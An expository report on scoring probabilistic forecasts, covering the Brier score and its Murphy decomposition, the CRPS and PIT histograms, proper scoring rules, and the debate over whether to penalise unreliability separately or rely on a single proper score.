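# Accuracy and reliability in probabilistic forecasting: how the trade-off is scored, and reliability as a regulariser

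## How probability forecasts are scored

A probability forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes instead of naming one of them. For a yes/no event, the forecast is a single number between 0 and 1, as when a meteorologist puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70 per cent. For a quantity, it is a full distribution, as when a central bank publishes one for next year's inflation. The distribution is usually given as a cumulative distribution function F, where F(z) is the probability that the quantity is at most z. People make some of these forecasts by judgement, but weather models, statistical regressions and machine-learning classifiers produce many more.

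A single outcome is weak evidence about a probability forecast. If it stays dry after a 70 per cent forecast of rain, the forecaster may still have been right. Checking a forecaster therefore takes a long record of forecasts and outcomes. People want the stated probabilities to match how often the events happen and the forecasts to distinguish one occasion from another. A forecaster can do well on one count and badly on the other, and specialists disagree about how to judge and train forecasts when that happens.

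### Reliability, sharpness, resolution and accuracy

Reliability is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster's rain forecasts are reliable if it rains on about 80 per cent of the days given an 80 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers usually call this property calibration. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, points out that a forecaster who always announces the event's long-run frequency (the base rate, or in meteorology the climatology) is reliable, though few people would find the forecast informative.

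Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are. For yes/no events, sharp forecasts lie close to 0 or 1. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) distinguishes sharpness, a property of the forecasts alone, from reliability, a joint property of the forecasts and the events. A forecaster can therefore produce sharp forecasts by claiming more confidence than the evidence supports.

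Resolution is how much the observed frequency of an event differs between occasions that received different forecasts. If it rains much more often after a forecast of 90 per cent than after one of 10 per cent, the forecasts have resolution. They would have just as much if the forecaster had swapped the two numbers. *Forecast verification*, a web guide by meteorologists, likewise says that a system that separates one type of outcome from another has resolution even if its forecasts are wrong.

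Accuracy is the average of a proper score over many forecasts. A scoring rule assigns a number to each pair of forecast and outcome, and it is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. Accuracy in this sense includes reliability. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) characterises accurate forecasts of every type by reliability and resolution together.

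Authors use these words differently, which causes confusion. "Accuracy" often means the share of yes/no forecasts that were right. *Forecast verification* also gives this formula, with a made-up year in which 304 of 365 daily rain forecasts were correct, an accuracy of 83 per cent. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) use "accuracy" for correct class labels and "sharpness" for what this report calls resolution. When they write that one recalibration method does not affect accuracy, they mean that the most probable class stays the same, though the average proper score can change considerably.

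### The Brier score

The oldest of the common scores is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Code the outcome $y_t$ as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For N forecasts $p_t$ the score is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t-y_t)^2 .$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives rain a probability of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, and a forecast of 0 or 1 scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong.

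Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed the squared errors over both categories, rain and no rain, so the original version runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the modern one. Multi-class work in machine learning still sums over the classes, so Brier scores from different papers are not always on the same scale. Brier's illustration was a set of ten forecasts that scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill who put rain at 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. (On today's scale, 0.095 and 0.21.)

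The comparison with a constant forecast matters because easy problems give low Brier scores. If an event happens on one in a hundred occasions, a constant forecast of 0.01 has a Brier score of 0.0099 but contains no information about which occasion it will happen on. Meteorologists therefore often report a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the Brier score of always forecasting the base rate. The skill score is 0 for the base-rate forecast and 1 for perfect forecasts.

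### The reliability diagram

Brier also grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability and recorded how often it rained in each group. It rained 7 per cent of the time for forecasts below 20 per cent, 10 per cent for forecasts of 20 to 40, 29 per cent for 40 to 60, 40 per cent for 60 to 80, and 50 per cent for 80 to 100.

A reliability diagram plots such a table, with the forecast probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. Reliable forecasts lie on the diagonal. Brier's points fall further and further below it because the forecasters gave rain too high a probability, especially when they felt surest. The slope of the curve reflects resolution, since a flat line means that the event is equally frequent whatever the forecast. Most diagrams include a small histogram of how often the forecaster used each probability, which shows how sharp the forecasts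 are.

When forecasts can take any value, the analyst must group them into bins, and the choice of bins can change the result. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven equal bins and got three drastically different plots. They instead use isotonic regression. They assume that the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises, and fit the non-decreasing step curve closest to the outcomes. The flat stretches of the curve serve as bins, so the analyst doesn't have to choose them.

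### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score can be split into three parts. His derivation was long and partly geometric, but the same result follows from elementary facts about variance.

Suppose the forecaster uses only K different probabilities, $P_1$ to $P_K$. Let $n_k$ be the number of occasions with forecast $P_k$, let $f_k$ be the frequency of the event on those occasions, and let $\bar{o}$ be its frequency overall. Look at the occasions with forecast $P_k$ alone. Write the error $P_k-y$ as $(P_k-f_k)+(f_k-y)$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because $f_k$ is the mean of $y$ in this group, and so

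$$\text{mean of }(P_k-y)^2=(P_k-f_k)^2+f_k(1-f_k).$$

The last term is the variance of a quantity that is 1 with frequency $f_k$ and otherwise 0. The reliability term is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency across the groups, with each group weighted by its share of occasions. The refinement error is the same weighted average of the variances, and it is the Brier score that would remain if the forecaster replaced every $P_k$ with the matching $f_k$.

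The refinement error splits once more. The variance of all the outcomes, $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$, equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the group frequencies around $\bar{o}$. Rearranging gives Murphy's result:

$$B=\underbrace{\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}(P_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

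Despite its name, the reliability term measures unreliability, so it is zero for perfectly reliable forecasts. Resolution is subtracted, so higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so forecasters cannot change it.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* writes the same three terms without sums over groups. It uses the scores of the forecasts as issued, the forecasts after recalibration (every $P_k$ relabelled as $f_k$), and a constant forecast of the base rate. Reliability is the issued score minus the recalibrated score, which is the amount by which relabelling would improve the score. Resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score, and uncertainty is the base-rate score.

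Murphy's sum is exact only if the forecaster uses a limited set of values. Siegert explains that when analysts bin continuous forecasts, they are in effect splitting the score of the bin averages, and the parts no longer add up to the score of the original forecasts. Very fine bins don't solve this, because if every forecast has its own bin, each $f_k$ is 0 or 1 and the whole Brier score is counted as unreliability. On real data, the reliability term is therefore an estimate that depends on the recalibration method, whereas the Brier score is a simple average that anyone can recompute.

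### Continuous quantities: the CRPS and the PIT histogram

For a quantity such as temperature, the usual counterpart of the Brier score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Pick any threshold z. The question whether the temperature will be at most z is a yes/no question, the forecast distribution answers it with the probability F(z), and that answer has a Brier score. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds:

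$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the observed value y is at most z and 0 otherwise, so its graph against z steps from 0 to 1 at y. The CRPS is therefore the squared distance between the forecast curve and this step, just as the Brier score is the squared distance between a probability and 0 or 1.

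The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has the same units as the quantity being forecast. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly between 10 and 20 degrees has a CRPS of 0.83 degrees if 15 occurs and 3.33 degrees if 20 occurs. A forecast that puts all its probability on 15 scores 0 and 5 degrees in those cases, because the CRPS of a single-valued forecast is its absolute error.

Forecasters use probability integral transform (PIT) values to check whether such distributions are reliable. A forecast's PIT value is F(y), its cumulative probability at the value y that occurred. If the distributions are reliable, the outcome should fall below the forecast's 10 per cent point on a tenth of occasions, below its 20 per cent point on a fifth, and so on. The PIT values then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their histogram is flat.

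When the histogram is not flat, forecasters usually use its shape to diagnose what is wrong with the forecasts. *Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017) illustrates this with 100,000 simulated observations from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.75 give a U shape, since too many outcomes land in the forecast's tails. Forecasts with a standard deviation of 2 give a hump, and a forecast mean that is off by half a unit gives a slope. Weather services often have an ensemble, a set of model runs from slightly different starting points, instead of a smooth distribution. They record the outcome's rank among the runs and read the resulting rank histogram in the same way.

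Ideal forecasts produce a flat PIT histogram, but so can flawed ones. Gneiting and colleagues showed this with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. In each round, a state μ comes from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues that second distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. A third forecaster adds a random distortion to the ideal forecast. The fourth, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, chooses at random among three flawed forecasts, two biased in opposite directions and one too wide. All four histograms look flat, so the PIT histogram tests for only a fairly weak kind of reliability. The CRPS does separate the ideal forecaster from the climatological one, with expected scores of about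 0.56 and 0.80.

### The same split for every proper score

Murphy's three parts are not a peculiarity of squared error. Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score (one that only the true probabilities can optimise) splits in the same way. The proof needs two quantities. The entropy e(q) is the expected score of a forecaster who states q when q is the truth. The divergence d(p, q) is the expected extra cost of stating p when q is the truth. For a proper score it is never negative. Write f for the frequency of the event given the forecast p. The average score is then

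$$e(\bar{o})-\text{mean of }d(\bar{o},f)+\text{mean of }d(p,f),$$

which is again uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Only the measure of distance changes from score to score.

| Score | Cost if y occurs | Divergence d(p, q) | Entropy e(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | $(p-y)^2$ | $(p-q)^2$ | $q(1-q)$ |
| Logarithmic | $-\log p_y$ | $\sum_k q_k\log(q_k/p_k)$ | $-\sum_k q_k\log q_k$ |
| CRPS | $\int(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\})^2dz$ | $\int(F(z)-G(z))^2dz$ | $\int G(z)(1-G(z))\,dz$ |

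In the last row, F is the forecast distribution and G is the true one. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Classifiers are usually trained on this score, under the name cross-entropy. Its divergence grows without limit as the forecast probability of an outcome that can happen approaches zero, and it is not a squared distance.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) further splits the refinement error into error from available information that the forecasts did not use and noise that the available information could not have removed. In its example, an event has probability 0.9 in half of cases and 0.1 in the other half, and a classifier that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Of the classifier's Brier score of 0.25, 0.09 is noise and the other 0.16 is lost information, which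 a reliability diagram would not show.

In 2000 Hersbach split the CRPS for ensemble forecasts into parts, with the reliability part closely tied to the rank histogram. The sorted members of an ensemble cut the scale into intervals. For each interval, Hersbach compared the share of members below it with the frequency of outcomes below it, squared the difference, and weighted it by the interval's average width. Resolution was whatever remained. Siegert points out that this remainder can be negative, and that an unreliable ensemble with a flat rank histogram is scored as reliable. In *Ensemble Verification II* (2016), Leutbecher warns trainees at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that Hersbach's reliability part does not equal the sum of the Brier reliability terms over thresholds.

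The choice of decomposition method matters more for some forecasts than for others. Siegert split the CRPS of 27 years of European summer temperature forecasts, which totalled 0.138 degrees, and found that the part due to unreliability was tiny by either method: 0.0016 by score differences and 0.0031 by Hersbach's method. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, found much wider disagreement for one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts at Frankfurt Airport. For the same forecasts, with a mean CRPS of 0.75, the part due to unreliability was 0.08 by a slightly modified Hersbach split, 0.16 by adding up Brier terms, and 0.34 by their own method, which extends isotonic regression to whole distributions. Trading accuracy against reliability therefore requires first choosing which decomposition defines reliability.

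### Three forecasters

One forecaster can do better than another on one part of the score and worse on another part. For example, three people forecast an event that happens on half of all occasions. Forecaster A says 0.9 on half the occasions and 0.1 on the rest, and the event happens 80% of the time when A says 0.9 and 20% of the time when A says 0.1. Forecaster B says 0.7 on half the occasions and 0.3 on the rest, and the event happens with exactly those frequencies. Forecaster C always says 0.5.

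| Forecaster | Forecasts | Observed frequencies | Reliability term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.7 or 0.3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A has the best Brier score even though it is overconfident and B and C are perfectly reliable. Overconfidence adds only 0.01 to A's score, while its better sorting of the occasions lowers the score by 0.05 more than B's sorting does. Even if A were much more overconfident and rounded every forecast to 0 or 1, its score would be 0.20, still better than B's.

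The logarithmic score penalises confident errors more heavily. It ranks the forecasts in the table in the same order (0.54 for A, 0.61 for B, 0.69 for C), but with forecasts of 0.99 and 0.01, A would score 0.93 and come last. This is consistent with Bröcker's general result that any proper score favours the better informed of two reliable forecasters. If one of them is unreliable, the ranking can't be predicted in advance, because one forecaster's lack of reliability may or may not outweigh the other's lack of resolution.

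In the Niamey rain data, the European Centre's raw ensemble had higher resolution than a statistically corrected version, but its poorer reliability outweighed that advantage on the Brier score. Its resolution was 0.044 against 0.030, and its reliability term, which is a penalty, was 0.066 against 0.018. Dimitriadis and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.266 for the raw forecasts and 0.232 for the corrected ones, where lower is better. The raw ensemble also did worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, which scored 0.244. The data cover only 86 days at one difficult site, so they don't show how well the ensemble performs in general.

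A has the better Brier score, even though anyone who takes A's 0.9 at face value acts on a false probability, which never happens to B's clients. One can accept that ranking, disqualify A until the forecasts are reliable, or further penalise A for the 0.01 that unreliability adds to the score. If the record is long enough to learn the right labels from, one can instead relabel A's 0.9 as 0.8 and A's 0.1 as 0.2, which lowers the score to 0.16.

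## The case for a single proper score

The simplest response to forecaster A is to accept the ranking, because A's Brier score already includes the 0.01 for overconfidence. If a judge adds a second penalty of λ times the reliability term, A's total becomes 0.17 + 0.01λ while B's stays at 0.21, so B wins when λ exceeds 4. The judge then counts A's overconfidence more than five times, and prefers the less informative forecaster because of an error that relabelling would fix.

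People who favour a single proper score hold that it already includes reliability and fixes how much unreliability a given gain in resolution is worth. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) describe a result by the statistician Mark Schervish that practically every proper score for yes/no events adds up the losses of people who use the forecasts to make simple decisions. This result explains where the score's trade-off between reliability and resolution comes from.

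Take a user who can pay a cost c to protect against an event that would otherwise cause a loss of 1. The user should pay whenever the probability of the event is above c. A user who acts on the forecast p wastes c by protecting against an event that doesn't happen, and wastes 1 − c by failing to protect against one that does. Now average over many users whose costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the event doesn't happen, the average waste is

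$$\int_0^p c\,dc=\frac{p^2}{2},$$

and if it does happen, the same calculation gives $(1-p)^2/2$. Both are exactly half the Brier score. For these users, 0.01 of unreliability costs as much as 0.01 of lost resolution, and a judge who counts the first one twice is no longer measuring what the forecasts cost them.

Real users' costs may not be evenly spread. The logarithmic score corresponds to a population in which far more users have costs near 0 or 1, where small differences in probability matter most. A judge who thinks the Brier score is too lenient about some errors can therefore choose another proper score that suits the users better, without adding a second term.

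### Why honesty gives the best expected score

The proof that the Brier score is proper takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the squared term is zero only if p = q, so any other forecast makes the expected score worse. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 from stating 0.7, 0.25 from stating 0.9 and 0.30 from stating 1.

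Other reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the judge used the absolute error instead of the squared error, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from saying 0.7 and only 0.30 from saying 1. Anyone who wanted a good score would then round every forecast to 0 or 1, and the judge would never learn what the forecaster believed. This is the incentive argument for propriety. Organisations use scores to reward forecasters and to choose between them, so the best way to get a good score should be to work out the probabilities carefully and report them. (Even the skill score from the previous section isn't exactly proper, though Gneiting and Raftery note that the benefit of hedging against it vanishes as the number of forecasts grows.)

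An improper score can do harm even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest, made in the first half of 2000 by a five-member ensemble whose spread was too small. They turned each ensemble into a normal distribution, multiplied its standard deviation by a factor r, and looked for the r with the best average score. Since typical errors were 1.55 times the typical spread, a sensible r should be above 1. Under four proper scores, the best r was between 1.62 and 2.41. Under two improper scores, which reward probability placed at or near the outcome, it was 0.05 and 0.02. Tuning the system on either improper score would have produced forecasts with almost no uncertainty.

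### Reliability as the absence of easy gains

Honest reports are reliable only if the beliefs behind them are right, and a trained model seldom learns the true probabilities. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a proper score guarantees when a model has not learned them. They started from the fact that, for any strictly proper score, a forecast is calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its probabilities improves its expected score.

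Both directions follow from propriety. If the event happens on a fraction v of the occasions with forecast v, then v is the true probability within that group, and no other forecast for the group can have a better expected score. If the event happens with some other frequency, then replacing v with that frequency strictly improves the score. Forecaster A fails this test. B and C pass it, so they could improve their scores only with new information, not by assigning different probabilities to the same groups.

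Whenever forecasts are unreliable, the proper score can still be improved, so the score already rewards a forecaster or training algorithm for correcting the unreliability. This supports the case against adding a second term for reliability.

Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also proved an approximate version. They call the possible improvement in the squared error the post-processing gap. To compute it, they allow only gentle relabellings, which move each forecast v to v + η(v), where η is a function that changes no faster than v itself. They measure unreliability by the smooth calibration error, which is the largest value that

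$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-f)\,\eta(f)\bigr]$$

can reach over all such functions with values between −1 and 1. Here f is the forecast and y the outcome. If the forecasts are reliable, the errors y − f average to zero at every forecast value, so no choice of η gives anything but zero. The theorem ties the two quantities together:

$$(\text{smooth calibration error})^2\;\le\;\text{post-processing gap}\;\le\;2\times\text{smooth calibration error}.$$

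The proof expands a square. Relabelling f as f + η(f) reduces the expected squared error by $2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-f)\eta(f)]-\mathbb{E}[\eta(f)^2]$. The first term is at most twice the smooth calibration error, and subtracting the second can only make the reduction smaller, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, let $\beta = \mathbb{E}[(y-f)\eta(f)]$ for any permitted η. Relabelling by βη then reduces the expected squared error by at least 2β² − β² = β².

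For forecaster A the gap is 0.01, the same as the reliability term, and the smooth calibration error is 0.04. The bounds are 0.0016 and 0.08. The square in the lower bound is a weakness for anyone relying on the theorem, however. If a forecaster always gives a fair coin a 0.6 chance of heads, the gap is only 0.01 but the smooth calibration error is 0.1. A score that relabelling could barely improve may therefore still leave noticeable unreliability. (For the logarithmic score, Błasiok and colleagues had to relabel on the log-odds scale, because on the probability scale a few overconfident forecasts can make the gap arbitrarily large while the smooth calibration error stays small.)

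The theorem offers an explanation for why researchers have found many large image classifiers and language models to be well calibrated, even though their developers trained them on a proper score with no reliability penalty. A gentle relabelling is a simple function, which a deep network can represent with a few extra layers. If such a relabelling would noticeably improve the score, further training or a slightly deeper network would probably have found it. Once developers have pushed the score as far as they can, a gentle relabelling should therefore improve it very little, which by the theorem means that unreliability is small.

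One version of this argument can be proved. Suppose training minimises the squared error plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity, the model family contains every gentle relabelling of each of its members, and a relabelling adds at most 1 to the complexity. Then the trained model's gap is at most λ, because otherwise the relabelled model would have a lower total. Its smooth calibration error is therefore at most √λ.

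The same reasoning explains some of the failures. Logistic regression can't represent most relabellings of its own output, so it can optimise a proper score and still be unreliable. An earlier generation of image classifiers was flexible enough but fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so a good score on the training data no longer meant a good score on new data. Błasiok and colleagues prove their results only for yes/no outcomes and for the expected score over the whole population, and they acknowledge that the link to networks trained in practice is heuristic. Their theory gives developers a reason to expect reliability from a proper score under certain conditions, but developers still have to check whether those conditions hold.

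### A criterion that useless intervals could win

The other half of the case concerns what happens when people do combine accuracy or sharpness with reliability in a criterion of their own. The best-known example comes from wind power. Grid operators often want a prediction interval, a range that should contain the output on, say, 90 per cent of occasions. Abbas Khosravi and colleagues proposed to judge such intervals by the coverage width-based criterion, or CWC:

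$$\text{CWC}=\bar w\,\bigl(1+\mathbf{1}\{c<c_0\}\,e^{\eta(c_0-c)}\bigr).$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average width of the intervals, c the coverage (the share of outcomes they contained), $c_0$ the target coverage, and η a positive constant set by the user. Lower values are better. If coverage reaches the target, only the width counts; otherwise the exponential term adds a steep penalty.

Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, objected that this criterion isn't proper, and gave a counterexample. Let a quantity lie between 0 and 1 with density $12(x-\tfrac12)^2$, so that values near the ends are most likely. A forecaster who knows this distribution issues the central 90 per cent interval, from 0.017 to 0.983, and has a CWC of 0.966. A second forecaster chooses at random, issuing the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out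 of ten and the single point 0.5 otherwise. The whole range always contains the outcome and the single point never does, so the coverage is 90 per cent as required. The average width, and therefore the CWC, is 0.9, which is a better score than the first forecaster's even though the random forecasts are useless.

A forecaster can exploit the formula even more easily by always issuing a single point. Because the formula multiplies the penalty by the width, which is then zero, the forecaster gets a perfect CWC of 0 despite never covering an outcome.

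The interval score, a proper alternative, had existed since around 1970. It is the width of the interval plus, if the outcome falls outside, a multiple of the distance from the outcome to the nearest endpoint. For 90 per cent intervals the multiple is 20. Lower scores are better, and in Pinson and Tastu's example the interval score correctly ranks the informed forecaster, with an expected score of 0.98, ahead of the random one, with 1.65.

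Gneiting and Raftery had found the same problem before the wind-power dispute. They simulated 100,000 forecasts of a process whose variability changes over time, and compared intervals that all covered very nearly 95 per cent of outcomes. Intervals that other researchers had designed to be as narrow as possible at that coverage averaged 3.79 in width, against 4.00 for intervals based on the true distribution at each step. Their average was lower because they shrank to a point when the outcome was most uncertain. Their interval score was worse, at 10.64 against 9.55.

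Khosravi and his co-author had used the CWC in two papers on wind farms, both to tune their neural networks and to compare methods, so Pinson and Tastu argued that readers could not tell which method was better. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2014) also criticised the work in *Discussion of “Combined Nonparametric Prediction Intervals for Wind Power Generation”*. Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied by analysing how the CWC had affected their published intervals and discussing alternatives. The CWC was still the primary measure in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025), whereas *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) mentions it but prefers the interval score.

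### Measures of reliability that reward misreporting

The CWC contains no proper score, so its failure doesn't show that every combined objective fails. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) proves that a strictly proper score stays strictly proper when a proper penalty is added, because the honest report minimises both terms and therefore their sum. The combined objective may no longer be proper if a forecaster can lower the penalty by misreporting, which is possible with most measures of unreliability.

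Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues made the first systematic study of the problem in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024). They call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least approximately minimises the expected penalty by stating them. The measure they and others discuss most is the expected calibration error, which is Murphy's reliability term with absolute gaps in place of squared ones. It is far from truthful, as a simplified version of an example from *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) shows.

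Suppose there are 300 events. The first 100 are fair coin flips, the next 100 are certain not to happen, and the last 100 are certain to happen. An honest forecaster who knows this says 0.5, then 0, then 1. By chance, 60 of the coins come up heads, so 60 per cent of the events forecast at 0.5 happen, and the honest forecaster's expected calibration error is 0.033. A strategic forecaster sees the surplus of heads and keeps saying 0.5 for 20 of the events that are certain not to happen. Now 60 of the 120 events forecast at 0.5 happen, and the calibration error is zero.

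The Brier score penalises the trick, since the 20 false forecasts raise it from 0.083 to 0.100. But if a judge ranks forecasters on the Brier score plus λ times the calibration error, the trick improves the combined score as soon as λ is above 0.5. It can also work at smaller weights. If the later events had a true probability of 0.45 instead of 0, calling them 0.5 would raise the expected Brier score by only 0.0025 for each forecast, and the trick would improve the combined score at a much lower λ. The worries about double counting and gaming are therefore connected, because an extra term can remove the incentive for honesty that the proper score provides on its own.

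Haghtalab and colleagues found large gaps of this sort in all the existing measures they examined except proper scores. Proper scores are truthful by definition, but they don't measure reliability alone. A forecaster who correctly gives every fair coin toss a probability of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, however many tosses there are. To reduce the gap, Haghtalab and colleagues computed the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the occasions. Forecasters don't know which past errors will count, so they gain little by correcting for them, and honesty is optimal up to a constant factor. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes a different incentive, to exaggerate uncertainty, which arises in one measure built around users' decisions and isn't removed by random subsets alone.

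Forecasters can lower their calibration error by misreporting even when they can't see earlier outcomes. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider a batch of forecasts made at once, for events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Honest forecasts are then all different, so each forms its own group with an observed frequency of 0 or 1, and the calibration error is at least 1/3. Someone who says 0.5 every time has an error close to zero. They prove that on all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every forecast with the average of all the forecasts never worsens the score, whatever the outcomes.

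The cause is sampling noise. In a group of n forecasts, the observed frequency differs from the true one by chance, and the squared difference is on average proportional to 1/n. Murphy's reliability term weights each group by its size, so each group adds about the same amount of noise whatever its size. Forecasters can therefore reduce the total noise by using fewer groups, which makes their forecasts less informative. Hartline and colleagues removed this incentive by changing the weights. They split the forecasts at a random cut point, add up forecast minus outcome on each side, square each sum without dividing by the number of forecasts on that side, and average over cut points. The total noise is then on average the same however the forecaster groups the occasions, so the forecaster can improve the score only by reducing real errors.

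This matters for comparing models as well as for rewarding forecasters. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025), Lu, Wu and colleagues measured the calibration of many versions of one image classifier, trained on different amounts and selections of data. When they changed the number of bins from 5 to 2,000, the relation between calibration and predictive quality reversed under a standard calibration error but stayed the same under a truthful error averaged over the classes.

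Gokul and colleagues proved that, for forecasts made one after another, no calibration measure can be exactly truthful while also giving vanishing error to calibrated forecasts and lasting error to miscalibrated ones. An unlucky history can always occur in which dishonesty scores better. Suppose a long run of fair coins all come up tails, followed by a run of events that were certain to happen. A forecaster who says 0.5 throughout can look perfectly reliable, while an honest one looks very unreliable. Such histories are extremely rare, so the gain from dishonesty can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues get very close to truthfulness by ignoring errors small enough to be noise and adding a small multiple of the squared error, which is a proper score, to the calibration measure.

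### Penalties used only in training

Supporters of reliability penalties can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that a penalty applied only while a model is being fitted gives nobody a reason to misstate their beliefs. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) fit models of British wind speeds to a proper score plus a measure of unreliability. Other people can still judge the finished forecasts on a proper score alone. *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training* (2019) describes a similar objective from Wan, one of the critics of the CWC, who adds the error in coverage to the interval score.

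The reply answers the argument about human honesty as long as the penalty is used only in training. If developers start to compete on the penalised measure, the incentive returns. The reply is weaker against the broader point that improper objectives favour bad forecasts. Nobody was gaming the sea-level pressure forecasts, yet the best r was still near zero under two of the scores. An optimiser lowers its objective in any way the model allows, and it can lower calibration error by making forecasts less distinct from one another.

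With unlimited data, adding the reliability penalty does not move the optimum, because the true probabilities have a penalty of zero and also the best possible proper score. The distortion comes from sampling noise, so it should be worst if the training algorithm computes the penalty on small batches. A truthful measure such as Hartline and colleagues' avoids this problem.

The double-counting objection applies in training too, because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. If a model can represent the true probabilities and has plenty of data, training with the proper score already leads to them, and a reliability penalty adds nothing. Wessel and colleagues answer that most forecasting models are misspecified, meaning that no parameter setting gives the true distribution. The best average score is then a compromise and may go to informative but unreliable forecasts. A defender of the single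 score would accept that compromise because the score already counts the unreliability, but someone who needs to take the stated probabilities at face value may not.

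## The case for reliability first and sharpness second

Some specialists won't accept false probabilities in exchange for better resolution. Gneiting and colleagues express this position as a rule to maximise the sharpness of the forecast distributions subject to calibration. The rule excludes unreliable forecasts, however informative they are, and selects the sharpest of the rest. Of the three forecasters in the first section, it excludes A, who says 0.9 when the event happens 80 per cent of the time. It then selects B over C, since forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 are sharper than a constant 0.5. Someone hiring by the Brier score would choose A instead, because A scores best.

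### What a false probability costs the user

Weisheimer and Palmer (2014), in *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts*, argue for reliability from the point of view of someone who must act on a forecast. Suppose a farmer has a usual crop, and another that pays only if the season is wet. In most years the seasonal forecast hardly differs from the long-run climate, so the farmer plants the usual crop and loses nothing by consulting the forecast. Occasionally the forecast gives above-average rain a chance of more than 80 per cent, and the farmer switches. If only half of those seasons turn out wet, the farmer may lose everything they hoped to gain by switching.

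The users in the previous section can pay a cost c to avoid a loss of 1. Without a forecast, a user with c = 0.85 never pays for protection and loses 0.5 per occasion on average. If this user follows A, they pay 0.85 on the half of occasions when A forecasts 0.9, although the event then has a probability of only 0.8, and their average cost rises to 0.525. If they follow B, they still never pay, because B never forecasts above 0.7, and their average loss stays at 0.5.

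Everyone whose cost lies between 0.8 and 0.9, or between 0.1 and 0.2, does worse by trusting A than by ignoring the forecasts. This can't happen with a reliable forecaster if the user minimises expected cost, because each stated probability is the true one for the group of occasions on which it appears. But everyone with a cost between 0.2 and 0.8 does better with A than with B. The Brier score correctly reflects how the average user fares, while reliability ensures that no such cost-minimising user does worse by trusting the forecasts. Whether the average or this guarantee matters more depends on whether the forecaster serves a large population or someone who can't risk being misled.

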